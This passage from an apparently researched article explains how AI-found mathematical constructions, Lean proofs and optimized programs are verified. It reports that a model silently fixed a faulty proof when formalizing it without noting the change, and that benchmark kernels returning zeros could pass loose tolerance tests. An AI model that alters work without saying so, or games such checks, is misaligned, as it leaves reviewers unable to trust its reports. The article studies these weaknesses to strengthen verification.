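For two steps with heights 2 and 1, the possible sums are 4, 4 and 1, which gives C ≤ 4 × 4/9, or about 1.778. Ten well-chosen steps give a bound below 1.571. AlphaEvolve lowered the best published bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032. If the heights are fractions, the evaluator can calculate the bound exactly.

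The moving-sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Each candidate gives the sofa's position at a list of moments. An evaluator that checked only those moments could miss the sofa cutting through a wall at some point between them. The team therefore counted only the area that provably stays inside the corridor throughout the motion.

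A limit on how far the sofa moves can rule out collisions between checked moments. If no point of the sofa travels more than 0.001 between one check and the next, a point that starts more than 0.001 from every wall can't reach one in that time. The resulting score may be slightly too low, but it never exceeds the area of a sofa that fits.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits of each number. Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two integers, but the integers can become very long. Georgiev and colleagues tried both on a problem about a function and its Fourier transform. They describe the floating-point evaluator as fast but leaky and the rational one as slower but more reliable.

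A search can also use approximate numbers and convert the best result to an exact one afterwards. In the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, the evaluator added up the overlaps between spheres, and an arrangement with a total below about 10⁻²⁰ could be made exact. Novikov and colleagues published the 593 sphere directions as points with integer coordinates. The proof requires the distance between any two points to be at least the distance from the origin to the farthest point. In the triangle formed by any two points and the origin, no side is then longer than the one between the points, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, the minimum at which two equal spheres can touch a third without overlapping. A computer can compare the squared distances for all 175,528 pairs using only integers.

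Interval arithmetic works when the numbers have no convenient exact form. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, then rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step. If x lies between 1.414 and 1.415, for example, x² must lie between 1.999 and 2.003. To show that two circles don't overlap, the evaluator checks that the lower limit for the distance between their centres is at least the upper limit for the sum of their radii. If the limits don't settle whether the circles overlap, it rejects the packing. The search may lose a good packing this way, but the evaluator never accepts one whose circles overlap.

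A single interval is also enough to reject the earlier example, 0.01 − sin²(10πx), which passes a test at eleven selected points. For every x between 0.04 and 0.05, sin²(10πx) lies between 0.90 and 1, so the function lies between −0.99 and −0.89.

Checking an equation takes one more step, because interval arithmetic gives a range of values rather than exactly zero. The evaluator can prove that a true solution lies near the approximate one. For example, x² − 2 is negative at 1.414 and positive at 1.415, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Fixed-point theorems extend this idea to systems of equations.

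Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere where the average of every polynomial up to some degree equals its average over the whole sphere. Their evaluator accepted any error below 10⁻⁸. They report improvements for degrees 19 and 21, but call the constructions high-precision candidates and leave the proof to future work.

Circle packings are simpler to check because the conditions they must satisfy are all inequalities. Sander's checker shrinks the packing slightly to remove errors caused by limited numerical precision. Reducing each of 26 radii by 10⁻¹² would lower the sum of the radii by only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

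### Bounds from one side only

The 512-point cap set proves that the maximum in eight dimensions is at least 512, but it doesn't show whether 513 is possible. The four-point example has the same limitation. No point can be added to it, because its six pairs rule out all five remaining points of the grid, but a different set might still have five points. Ruling that out by brute force means checking all 126 sets of five. In eight dimensions, the number of 513-point sets has more than 700 digits, so proving an upper bound requires a mathematical argument that covers them all.

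The lower and upper bounds can be far apart. In 11 dimensions, the maximum number of spheres that can touch the central one is between 593 and 868, and Georgiev and colleagues had no method for using AlphaEvolve to lower the upper bound.

A theorem can also turn the search for an upper bound into a construction problem. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill space. AlphaEvolve searched for such functions. It matched Cohn and Elkies's figures to four digits in low dimensions and improved on them in higher ones, but did not set a new record.

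A search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove a conjecture, but it can suggest a theorem. The study includes unsuccessful attempts to refute several conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs and Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices. In another experiment, the team thought it knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for all polynomials of a given degree. For each other pair, it used AlphaEvolve to look for a polynomial that violated the inequality. AlphaEvolve found none for some pairs, and the mathematicians realized that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They conjectured the stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

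### Ramsey numbers and the cost of exact checks

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n points contains r points that are all joined to one another or s points with no lines between them. A ring of five points contains neither three points that are all joined to one another nor three with no lines between them, which proves that R(3, 3) is at least 6. An upper bound requires a proof that every graph of a given size contains at least one of these patterns.

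AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers in 2026, five of them by one. The largest gain was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219. The paper, the second titled *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, describes a score that combines an exact check with credit for near misses. Each program returns a valid graph and a larger one that may contain violations. The score gives one point per vertex of the valid graph, with a multiplier if that graph equals or beats the record. The larger graph adds a bonus of at most half a point, depending on how few violations it has. The bonus can guide the search but can't outweigh one extra vertex in a valid graph.

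Exact algorithms can check such a graph without listing most of its sets of points. A graph with 236 points, the size needed to prove that R(4, 20) is at least 237, has about 5 × 10²⁸ sets of 20 points. The algorithms skip whole families of these sets as soon as they can rule out every set in the family. According to *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, counting the forbidden patterns wasn't the limiting factor at these sizes.

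*Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) reports a newer record, a graph with 251 points arranged in a circle, where a list of 32 distances determines which points are joined. The graph looks the same from every point, so any set of 20 points with no two joined could be rotated to include point 0. To rule out such a set, Yu's program only had to show that the 186 points not joined to point 0 contain no set of 19 with no two joined, which took about 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor. The paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can repeat the check from the 32 numbers.

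Yu found the graph with a conventional randomized search restricted to patterns from number theory. AlphaEvolve had raised the bound by three about five months earlier, and Yu raised it by another 15, so a new record can still be far from the best possible value.

The gadgets in the 2025 paper *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* took much more computation to check. The number of conditions grows roughly as kᵐ, where k is the number of values a variable can take and m is the number of variables. The largest gadget, with k = 4 and m = 19, has about 275 billion conditions, so one check would take about three days at a million conditions per second. AlphaEvolve made the scorer 10,000 times as fast, which would reduce that to under 30 seconds. The researchers used fast scorers during the search, then rechecked the final gadgets by brute force so that their theorems wouldn't depend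 on the faster code.

Another way to reduce the computation is to have each candidate include part of its own proof. For a different result in the same paper, the researchers wanted graphs of a special kind with as large an unjoined set as possible. Finding the largest unjoined set takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph, but checking that a given set is unjoined is easy, so they had each candidate include both a graph and an unjoined set. The search found a graph with 163 points, 74 of them in the unjoined set, while earlier researchers had used graphs with at most 12 points. This method doesn't work for Ramsey graphs, because the evaluator has to confirm that no unjoined set of the forbidden size exists, and no single example can show that.

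## Proof checkers as evaluators

A single construction can't prove an upper bound, which needs a general argument. A computer can check such an argument if somebody writes it in a formal language with exact rules. Most recent AI work of this kind uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning a system for stating theorems and checking their proofs. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

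```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
  Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first line is the statement. It takes three whole numbers a, b and c, assumes a ≤ b (named h₁) and b ≤ c (named h₂), and concludes a ≤ c. The second line proves this by applying a library theorem, Nat.le_trans, which turns proofs of x ≤ y and y ≤ z into a proof of x ≤ z.

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that these pieces fit together. Since h₁ proves a ≤ b, x must be a and y must be b. Since h₂ proves b ≤ c, b matches y, and z must be c. The result is a proof of a ≤ c, as the statement requires. If h₁ and h₂ were in the opposite order, y would have to be both c and a, and Lean would reject the proof. The kernel checked the library theorem's own proof in the same way, along with the theorems it relies on, down to a few axioms that Lean accepts without proof.

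This single check covers infinitely many triples of numbers, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Long proofs usually call tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A tactic may have bugs and a language model may write nonsense, but neither can make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the full proof they produce.

### What acceptance establishes

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant or whether the theorem is worth having. The little theorem above has a valid proof and its statement is the intended one, but it is not significant enough to publish.

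A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the intended one. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo et al., 2024) gives an example from a language model's translations of ordinary mathematics problems. The translated statement assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and it concluded that a certain angle equals 5π/3. Setting z = 0 gives 0 = −1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is trivial and has nothing to do with angles. The kernel correctly accepts it, because the theorem is valid as stated. To remove such statements, the researchers tried to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone.

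That filter misses statements that are consistent but easier than intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who asks for a natural number n with n − 5 = 0 may intend only 5, but 0 is also a correct answer. A prover that works through a long list of open problems will tend to solve the misstated ones first, because they are the easiest.

Lean can compile a file without errors even if the proof in it is invalid. Authors can add axioms, and a single false axiom makes every statement provable. The keyword "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. The kernel could also have a bug. Lean files can run code while they compile, so a malicious author could try to bypass the kernel. Anyone who uses Lean as an evaluator should therefore fix the statement in advance, allow only Lean's standard axioms,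 and recheck the finished proof in a separate process, preferably with an independently written checker.

*OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results from its model Astra in August 2026, and that the repository lists a "sorry" count of zero. Lean uses "sorry" to mark a missing proof, so a count of zero rules out marked gaps, but not added axioms or incorrectly formalized statements.

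### Intermediate signals

Lean rejects a proof with a hundred sound steps and one bad one, just as it rejects gibberish. This makes automated discovery harder than in matrix multiplication, where a search can reduce the number of multiplications a program uses.

Provers get more information by working one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or returns the remaining goals, so a search can drop an illegal step at once and continue from any position it has reached. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes some systems, such as ProofNet++, that feed the errors back to the language model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's checks on individual steps as training rewards. But a legal step isn't necessarily useful, and a position with one goal left may be further from a proof than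 a position with three. Provers therefore often use a trained network to estimate which positions are promising. A bad estimate wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted, since the kernel still has to check the complete proof.

Another approach splits a theorem into lemmas. With "sorry" in place of the missing proofs, Lean can confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and the system can then work on each lemma separately. *LeanMarathon* (2026) used this approach to formalize two research papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. It proved 258 lemmas and theorems, 111 of them for a single result on irrational numbers. The share of lemmas proved is a graded score, but it can mislead. A system that splits a theorem into 99 easy lemmas and one as hard as the theorem itself can reach 99 percent without making real progress.

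Checking a proof also takes computing time. *h1* (2026) tested a prover on Erdős problems and counted all 16 attempts at problem 125 as failures because Lean ran out of time. A timeout may reject a good proof, but that is less dangerous than accepting a bad one. Writing the formal statements and proofs usually takes more work than checking them. Wang and colleagues excluded problems that need a formal proof from their benchmark because they consider formal verification expensive to scale.

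### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. It was modeled on AlphaZero, an earlier system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the setup as a kind of game. A position consists of the current goal and the facts proved so far, a move is a tactic, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

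AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to translate about one million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Translation errors do little harm at this stage, because a wrongly translated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the Lean kernel checks the attempt correctly.

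AlphaProof also trains while it is trying to solve a hard problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and practises on those instead of the general collection. The variants give it some successes to learn from even while every attempt at the original problem scores zero.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including Problem 6, the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the combined score matched a silver medallist's. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so whether the Lean statements were accurate depended on them. The systems also had much more time than the contestants, who get two sessions of four and a half hours. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a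 medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that the computation took several days.

### Results since AlphaProof

Later systems did better on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. The same paper reports that another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. People had already discovered these proofs, and in eight dimensions Gauss started from a detailed plan that people had prepared.

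Solving open problems is stronger evidence that a checker can support discovery. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's prover Aristotle to obtain a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. The proof existed only in Lean at first, so the paper translates it into ordinary mathematics.

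Of 200 prose solutions proposed for Erdős problems, only 6.5 percent were "meaningfully correct", which *LeanMarathon* gives as a reason to formalize them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, takes this approach at scale with AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for Lean proofs of open problems.

### From a construction to a formal proof

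AlphaEvolve's search for Kakeya sets led to a formal proof that no human wrote. The problem is set in a d-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google model for mathematical reasoning, which proved that the construction is correct and derived a formula for its size:

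p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count of the points in the construction also gives 53. The team made the same comparison for several primes, which gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proofs. But a few matching cases can't prove a formula for infinitely many primes, so they had AlphaProof formalize the proof in Lean.

This worked because the proof was long but fairly elementary, and every fact it needed was already in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a good construction, but the checks failed. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave the size only approximately:

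p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16, with an error of at most some constant times p^(3/2)

Nobody knew the constant, so counting the points for particular primes couldn't confirm the formula. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger result, a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites company figures that some 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours and a second model formalized it in another 17. The essay reports finding no announcement by September 20 that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the Lean files, audited the axioms and confirmed that the statement matched the official problem.

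*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) then compared the Lean proof with OpenAI's written paper and found that the arguments differ. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. A bound on pressure and the argument for it also differ.

Lean can accept a formal version of a proof even when the written proof is wrong, because the model translating it may correct the error. In a school-level example, GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid proof.

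Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is therefore good evidence for the theorem but doesn't verify the paper, so a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still has to check it.

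### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A reader who checks the formal statement and the axioms of these results can trust the theorem without following the proof. The main evidence for the other results is a language model's prose, and OpenAI acknowledged that some could contain errors.

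The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements in others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Three withdrawals within a day are poor evidence of the overall error rate, because specialists had hardly begun to read the manuscripts.

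Later checks cover only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts near his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 Lean projects from OpenAI's library and compared their structure with mathlib's. In the OpenAI projects, 40 percent of the proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. Lean's kernel accepts both padded and concise proofs, so its check does not reward a prover for writing proofs that people can follow.

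Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unformalized results, because when review is imperfect, the share of results that pass it but are false depends on how often the model is right.

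## Establishing that a discovered program is correct

A search for faster programs also finds programs that are fast because they are wrong, such as a sorting routine that returns its input unchanged. An evaluator can check correctness by running the candidate on chosen inputs, comparing it with a trusted reference program on all inputs at once, or requiring a proof that it meets a written specification.

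| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The outputs are right for the inputs tried | The output for any other input |
| Equivalence checking | The candidate matches the reference program on every input | Errors in the reference program |
| Proof of a specification | The stated property holds for every input | Anything the specification leaves out or misstates |

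Equivalence checks and proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the machine. If the model ignores overflow, for example, a program can pass and still fail on a real chip.

### What random tests miss

Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer on one input in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent random tests all miss the bug is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If a bug makes a program fail on one input in 10,000, about 90 percent of candidates with that bug would pass 1,000 random tests. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes about 30,000 tests. If a program takes a 64-bit number and fails on only one value, trying every value at 500,000 tests per second would take more than a million years.

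These figures are also valid only if test inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a routine fails whenever two 32-bit numbers are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion draws, so 1,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the bug, but a list of customers' ages would trigger it at once. Programmers add such cases to their tests by hand, but this works less well for generated programs, which may fail in ways no programmer would think of.

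### When a finite set of tests is complete

A comparison network sorts a list with a fixed series of steps. Each step compares the values in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. By the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts all 256 lists of eight zeros and ones sorts every list of eight numbers, so there is no need to test all 40,320 orders of eight different numbers.

To see why, suppose the network fails on some list, leaving a larger number a before a smaller number b. We can replace every number in the original list that is at least a with 1 and every other number with 0. A step that puts the smaller of two numbers first also puts the smaller of their replacements first, so every replacement ends up where its number did. The output then has a 1 (from a) before a 0 (from b), so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

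For example, a faulty network for three items compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, and stops. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. Here a is 2 and b is 1, so the replacement list is 1, 1, 0. The network turns that list into 1, 0, 1, which is also unsorted.

For a network that sorts 16 items, the zero-one principle reduces the inputs to test from about 21 trillion orderings to 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones. But the principle holds only for comparison networks. A program that counts the zeros in its input, then writes that many zeros followed by ones, would pass all 256 tests for eight items but couldn't sort any other values.

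AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, used reinforcement learning to write short sorting routines in assembly language, the instructions a processor runs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes using all unsorted sequences of three items as test inputs for routines that sort three items. Tests can cover every case here too, because a routine that only compares and copies its inputs does the same thing to any two lists with the same relative order, and three values have only 13 relative orders, including ties.

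One of AlphaDev's improvements is correct only because of an earlier step in the routine. A standard fragment takes three values, A, B and C, and computes the smallest of them as its first output. AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. The earlier step guarantees that B is no larger than C, so the result is the same. On its own, the new fragment turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3 and loses the 1. An equivalence check that left out the guarantee would therefore reject a valid improvement.

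AlphaDev also produced a routine that decodes VarInt, a compact format for storing integers, about three times as fast as the human benchmark. The researchers checked its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, which is much weaker evidence than a complete set of tests. The LLVM project accepted the sorting routines for three, four and five items into its standard C++ library after a review.

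### Searching for an input on which two programs differ

When there are too many inputs to try, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver may still be able to cover them all. The solver takes a list of conditions on unknown values and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that there are none.

Suppose the reference program averages two 8-bit numbers, x and y, and rounds down. It stores their sum s in 16 bits to avoid overflow. A candidate saves space by storing the sum t in 8 bits, where numbers wrap around at 256. The check has four steps:

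1. Give both programs the same unknown inputs, x and y.
2. Write an equation for each instruction. The reference gives s = x + y and r = ⌊s/2⌋, and the candidate gives t = (x + y) mod 256 and c = ⌊t/2⌋.
3. Add the condition that the outputs differ, r ≠ c.
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy everything.

One possible answer is x = y = 200. The reference adds them to get 400 and returns 200. The candidate's sum wraps around to 144, so it returns 72. Anyone can confirm the bug by running both programs on these inputs.

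A better candidate computes

c = (x AND y) + ⌊(x XOR y)/2⌋

AND keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. The sum x + y counts the shared bits twice and the others once, so half the sum is the shared bits plus half the others. This is c, and no step in computing it overflows. The solver now reports that no values satisfy the conditions, which proves that the programs agree on every input.

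The solver can reach this answer without trying every pair. With one-bit numbers, it might first set x to 0. Both programs then return 0 whatever y is, so their outputs can't differ. If x is 1, both return y, so the outputs match again. On longer numbers, the solver records the cause of each dead end and skips all later combinations that share it. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so the solver has to skip whole groups at once.

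### Loops, memory and floating-point numbers

This method needs a fixed list of instructions, but a loop can repeat any number of times. A tool can write out the loop's body ten times, but the result covers only runs of up to ten rounds. Covering every run requires an invariant, a statement that stays true after each round. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the invariant is that the total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. The solver can check that this holds at the start and that each round preserves it, but a person or a program has to find the invariant first.

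Memory makes verification harder because two addresses may be the same. If a program writes 1 to address p and 2 to address q, swapping the writes doesn't change the result unless p equals q. The solver has to handle this possibility for every pair of memory accesses, and 50 accesses make 1,225 pairs.

Floating-point arithmetic breaks some rules of algebra. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A solver must therefore model the rounding in every operation, and it will correctly report that two programs differ even if the difference doesn't matter in practice.

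### Tests first, proof second

Superoptimization is the search for the fastest possible version of a short piece of machine code. An early system, STOKE, changed instructions at random and scored each version on correctness and estimated speed. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) found in *Stochastic Superoptimization* that they could run almost 500,000 tests per second but well under 100 equivalence checks. They therefore ran the tests first, 32 per program by default, and checked equivalence only when a candidate passed them all.

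The tests also gave the search a graded score, the number of wrong bits in the output, whereas the solver could only accept or reject a program. The score could still be misleading, because a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test when the goal is to round the input up to a power of two.

If the solver found an input on which the candidate and the original differed, STOKE added that input to the tests, so later candidates with the same bug failed a quick test. Schkufza and colleagues report that adding a few such inputs was usually enough to make the tests a good predictor of the solver's result.

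STOKE worked only on code without loops, and its random changes used only arithmetic and fixed-point instructions. To keep the solver fast, it treated 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. The solver therefore can't prove that 2 × x equals x + x, so it may reject a correct candidate. This simplification can't make it accept a wrong one, because programs that agree whatever the function is also agree when the function is multiplication.

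For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, STOKE found code 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler with full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The solver confirmed that STOKE's code was equivalent to the original.

### Limiting what the search can change

AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues required the final version to pass robust verification methods, which they don't describe, and the chip's designers confirmed that it was correct. Tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the example is better evidence that AlphaEvolve can edit a circuit safely than that this edit was needed.

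In other projects, Google avoided most of the correctness problem by restricting the search. AlphaEvolve's scheduling program could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had found suitable for a job. A bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. When AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication kernel, it could change only how the kernel divided the matrices into blocks. Novikov and colleagues consider such a kernel correct by construction because the mathematical operation stays the same. However, different blocks can change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result.

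### Numerical tolerance in GPU code

GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, add thousands of numbers in parallel, and a faster kernel often adds them in a different order. In half precision, adding 4,096 ones one at a time gives 2,048, because 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on gives the correct 4,096. Most kernels avoid such large errors by keeping running totals in higher precision, but small differences remain. An evaluator that required identical outputs would reject many good kernels, so evaluators usually accept an output if

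|candidate − reference| ≤ a + b × |reference|

where a and b are small tolerances. The tolerances must be large enough to allow for rounding and small enough to catch bugs, which isn't always possible. Suppose a kernel averages 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 but leaves the last one out of the sum. The result is off by at most 0.001, so the kernel passes if a is 0.01.

A kernel (GPU program) that does nothing useful can pass a correctness test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks when it re-examined KernelBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models write kernels. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, one reason was that some outputs fell within a noise floor of 0.01. If every correct output is within 0.01 of zero and the test tolerates errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Other tasks had a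 constant answer, such as the average of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1, so the average of 1,000 outputs is always 0.001. The Stanford lab changed some tasks whose outputs were almost zero so that the results would vary enough to test.

The choice of test inputs also matters. Softmax raises e to the power of each input, and in single precision this overflows for inputs above about 88.7. Subtracting the largest input first prevents this. A kernel that skips this step works on inputs from a standard normal distribution, which almost never exceed 5, but fails on much larger ones. The new version of KernelBench still uses normal inputs by default, but it can draw them from several other distributions, including a lognormal one in which about four values per million exceed 88.7.

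Kernels that only add and multiply can be compared exactly on inputs made of small whole numbers. If two matrices contain only whole numbers from −3 to 3, and each output is a sum of 4,096 products, no running total exceeds 36,864 in magnitude. Single precision stores whole numbers of this size exactly, so any order of addition gives the same result, and a kernel that skips a nonzero product gives a different one. The test doesn't check rounding or overflow on realistic inputs, so a tolerance check is still needed.

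### Programs with many threads

Some programs can give a wrong answer on an input they handled correctly before. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. Each thread reads the counter, then writes the new value. If both read before either writes, both write 6, and one update is lost. This happens in four of the six possible orders of the two reads and two writes, but a test may never trigger it because the read and write in each thread are close together. Longer threads have many more possible orders, and two threads with ten steps each have 184,756.

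In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they had an AI system design databases for particular hardware. With a $50 budget, the system produced a fast key-value store that lost updates. Another design performed well, but manual inspection revealed a data race, in which threads access the same memory unsafely, that the system's own checks had missed.

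The paper proposes a loop that tests and times each candidate. If a candidate beats the current best, a tool searches for a sequence of events that violates the specification. If the tool finds none, a language model writes a proof, and Verus, a verifier for programs in the Rust language, checks it. The computationally demanding check comes last, as it did in STOKE. The paper is still a plan, and it doesn't yet show that the proof step works on complete databases.

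### Quantum programs that nobody can test

An ordinary computer that simulates n qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, must generally track 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 qubits. Large quantum programs therefore cannot, in general, be tested until suitable quantum computers exist. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., November 17, 2026) describes a search at Google that used proofs in Lean instead of tests.

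Researchers wrote a specification for each problem, and teams of Gemini 4 agents filled in a program, its cost and the proofs. Lean checked that the program solved the stated problem within the permitted error and that its cost was no higher than claimed. For most problems, the cost was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines. A separate verifier rechecked every submission against a frozen copy of the specification.

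One task was to compute the arcsine of a 25-bit number with an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Here the agents could begin with a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. They then switched to proofs, and eventually used operations that those tests couldn't handle:

| Arcsine program | Qubits | T gates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline, at least | 245 | 440,576 | 108 million |
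| Search with fast tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 |
| Search with proofs, still testable | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 |
| Search with proofs, no restriction | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 |

Shirobokov and colleagues report a 290-fold improvement. The search with fast tests produced most of it, a factor of about 217, and the stages with proofs contributed a further factor of 1.35. The paper also notes that a more recent square-root circuit could improve the baseline by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the overall improvement to about 100-fold.

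Proof mattered more for three scientific simulations that were too large to test. The computing resources required fell by a factor of 11.8 for a problem in fusion research, 8.2 for a light-driven chemical reaction and 2.5 for an enzyme that breaks down medicines. Lean verified the resource requirements of the new programs, but the researchers calculated the baselines from published work, so the ratios depend partly on those calculations.

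The fusion result relied on a guarantee about the inputs, much as AlphaDev's sorting fragment did. The specification required correct results only for physically possible electron states, in which at most two electrons share a point in space. The agents used this limit to cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step required more computation. For the chemical reaction, the specification also covered physically impossible states, to match the baseline, which ruled out this kind of reduction.

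Verification also let the agent teams build on one another's programs without a person reviewing the code. A shared wiki accepted a new program only if it passed the verifier and, by default, cut the cost by at least 5 percent. In the chemistry problem, the record passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run, and the final program combined techniques from three teams. Averaged over the three simulations, 39 percent of the cost reduction came from ideas that teams took from the wiki or from scheduled discussions with other teams. The study doesn't include a comparison without verification, so it can't show how much slower the search would have been.

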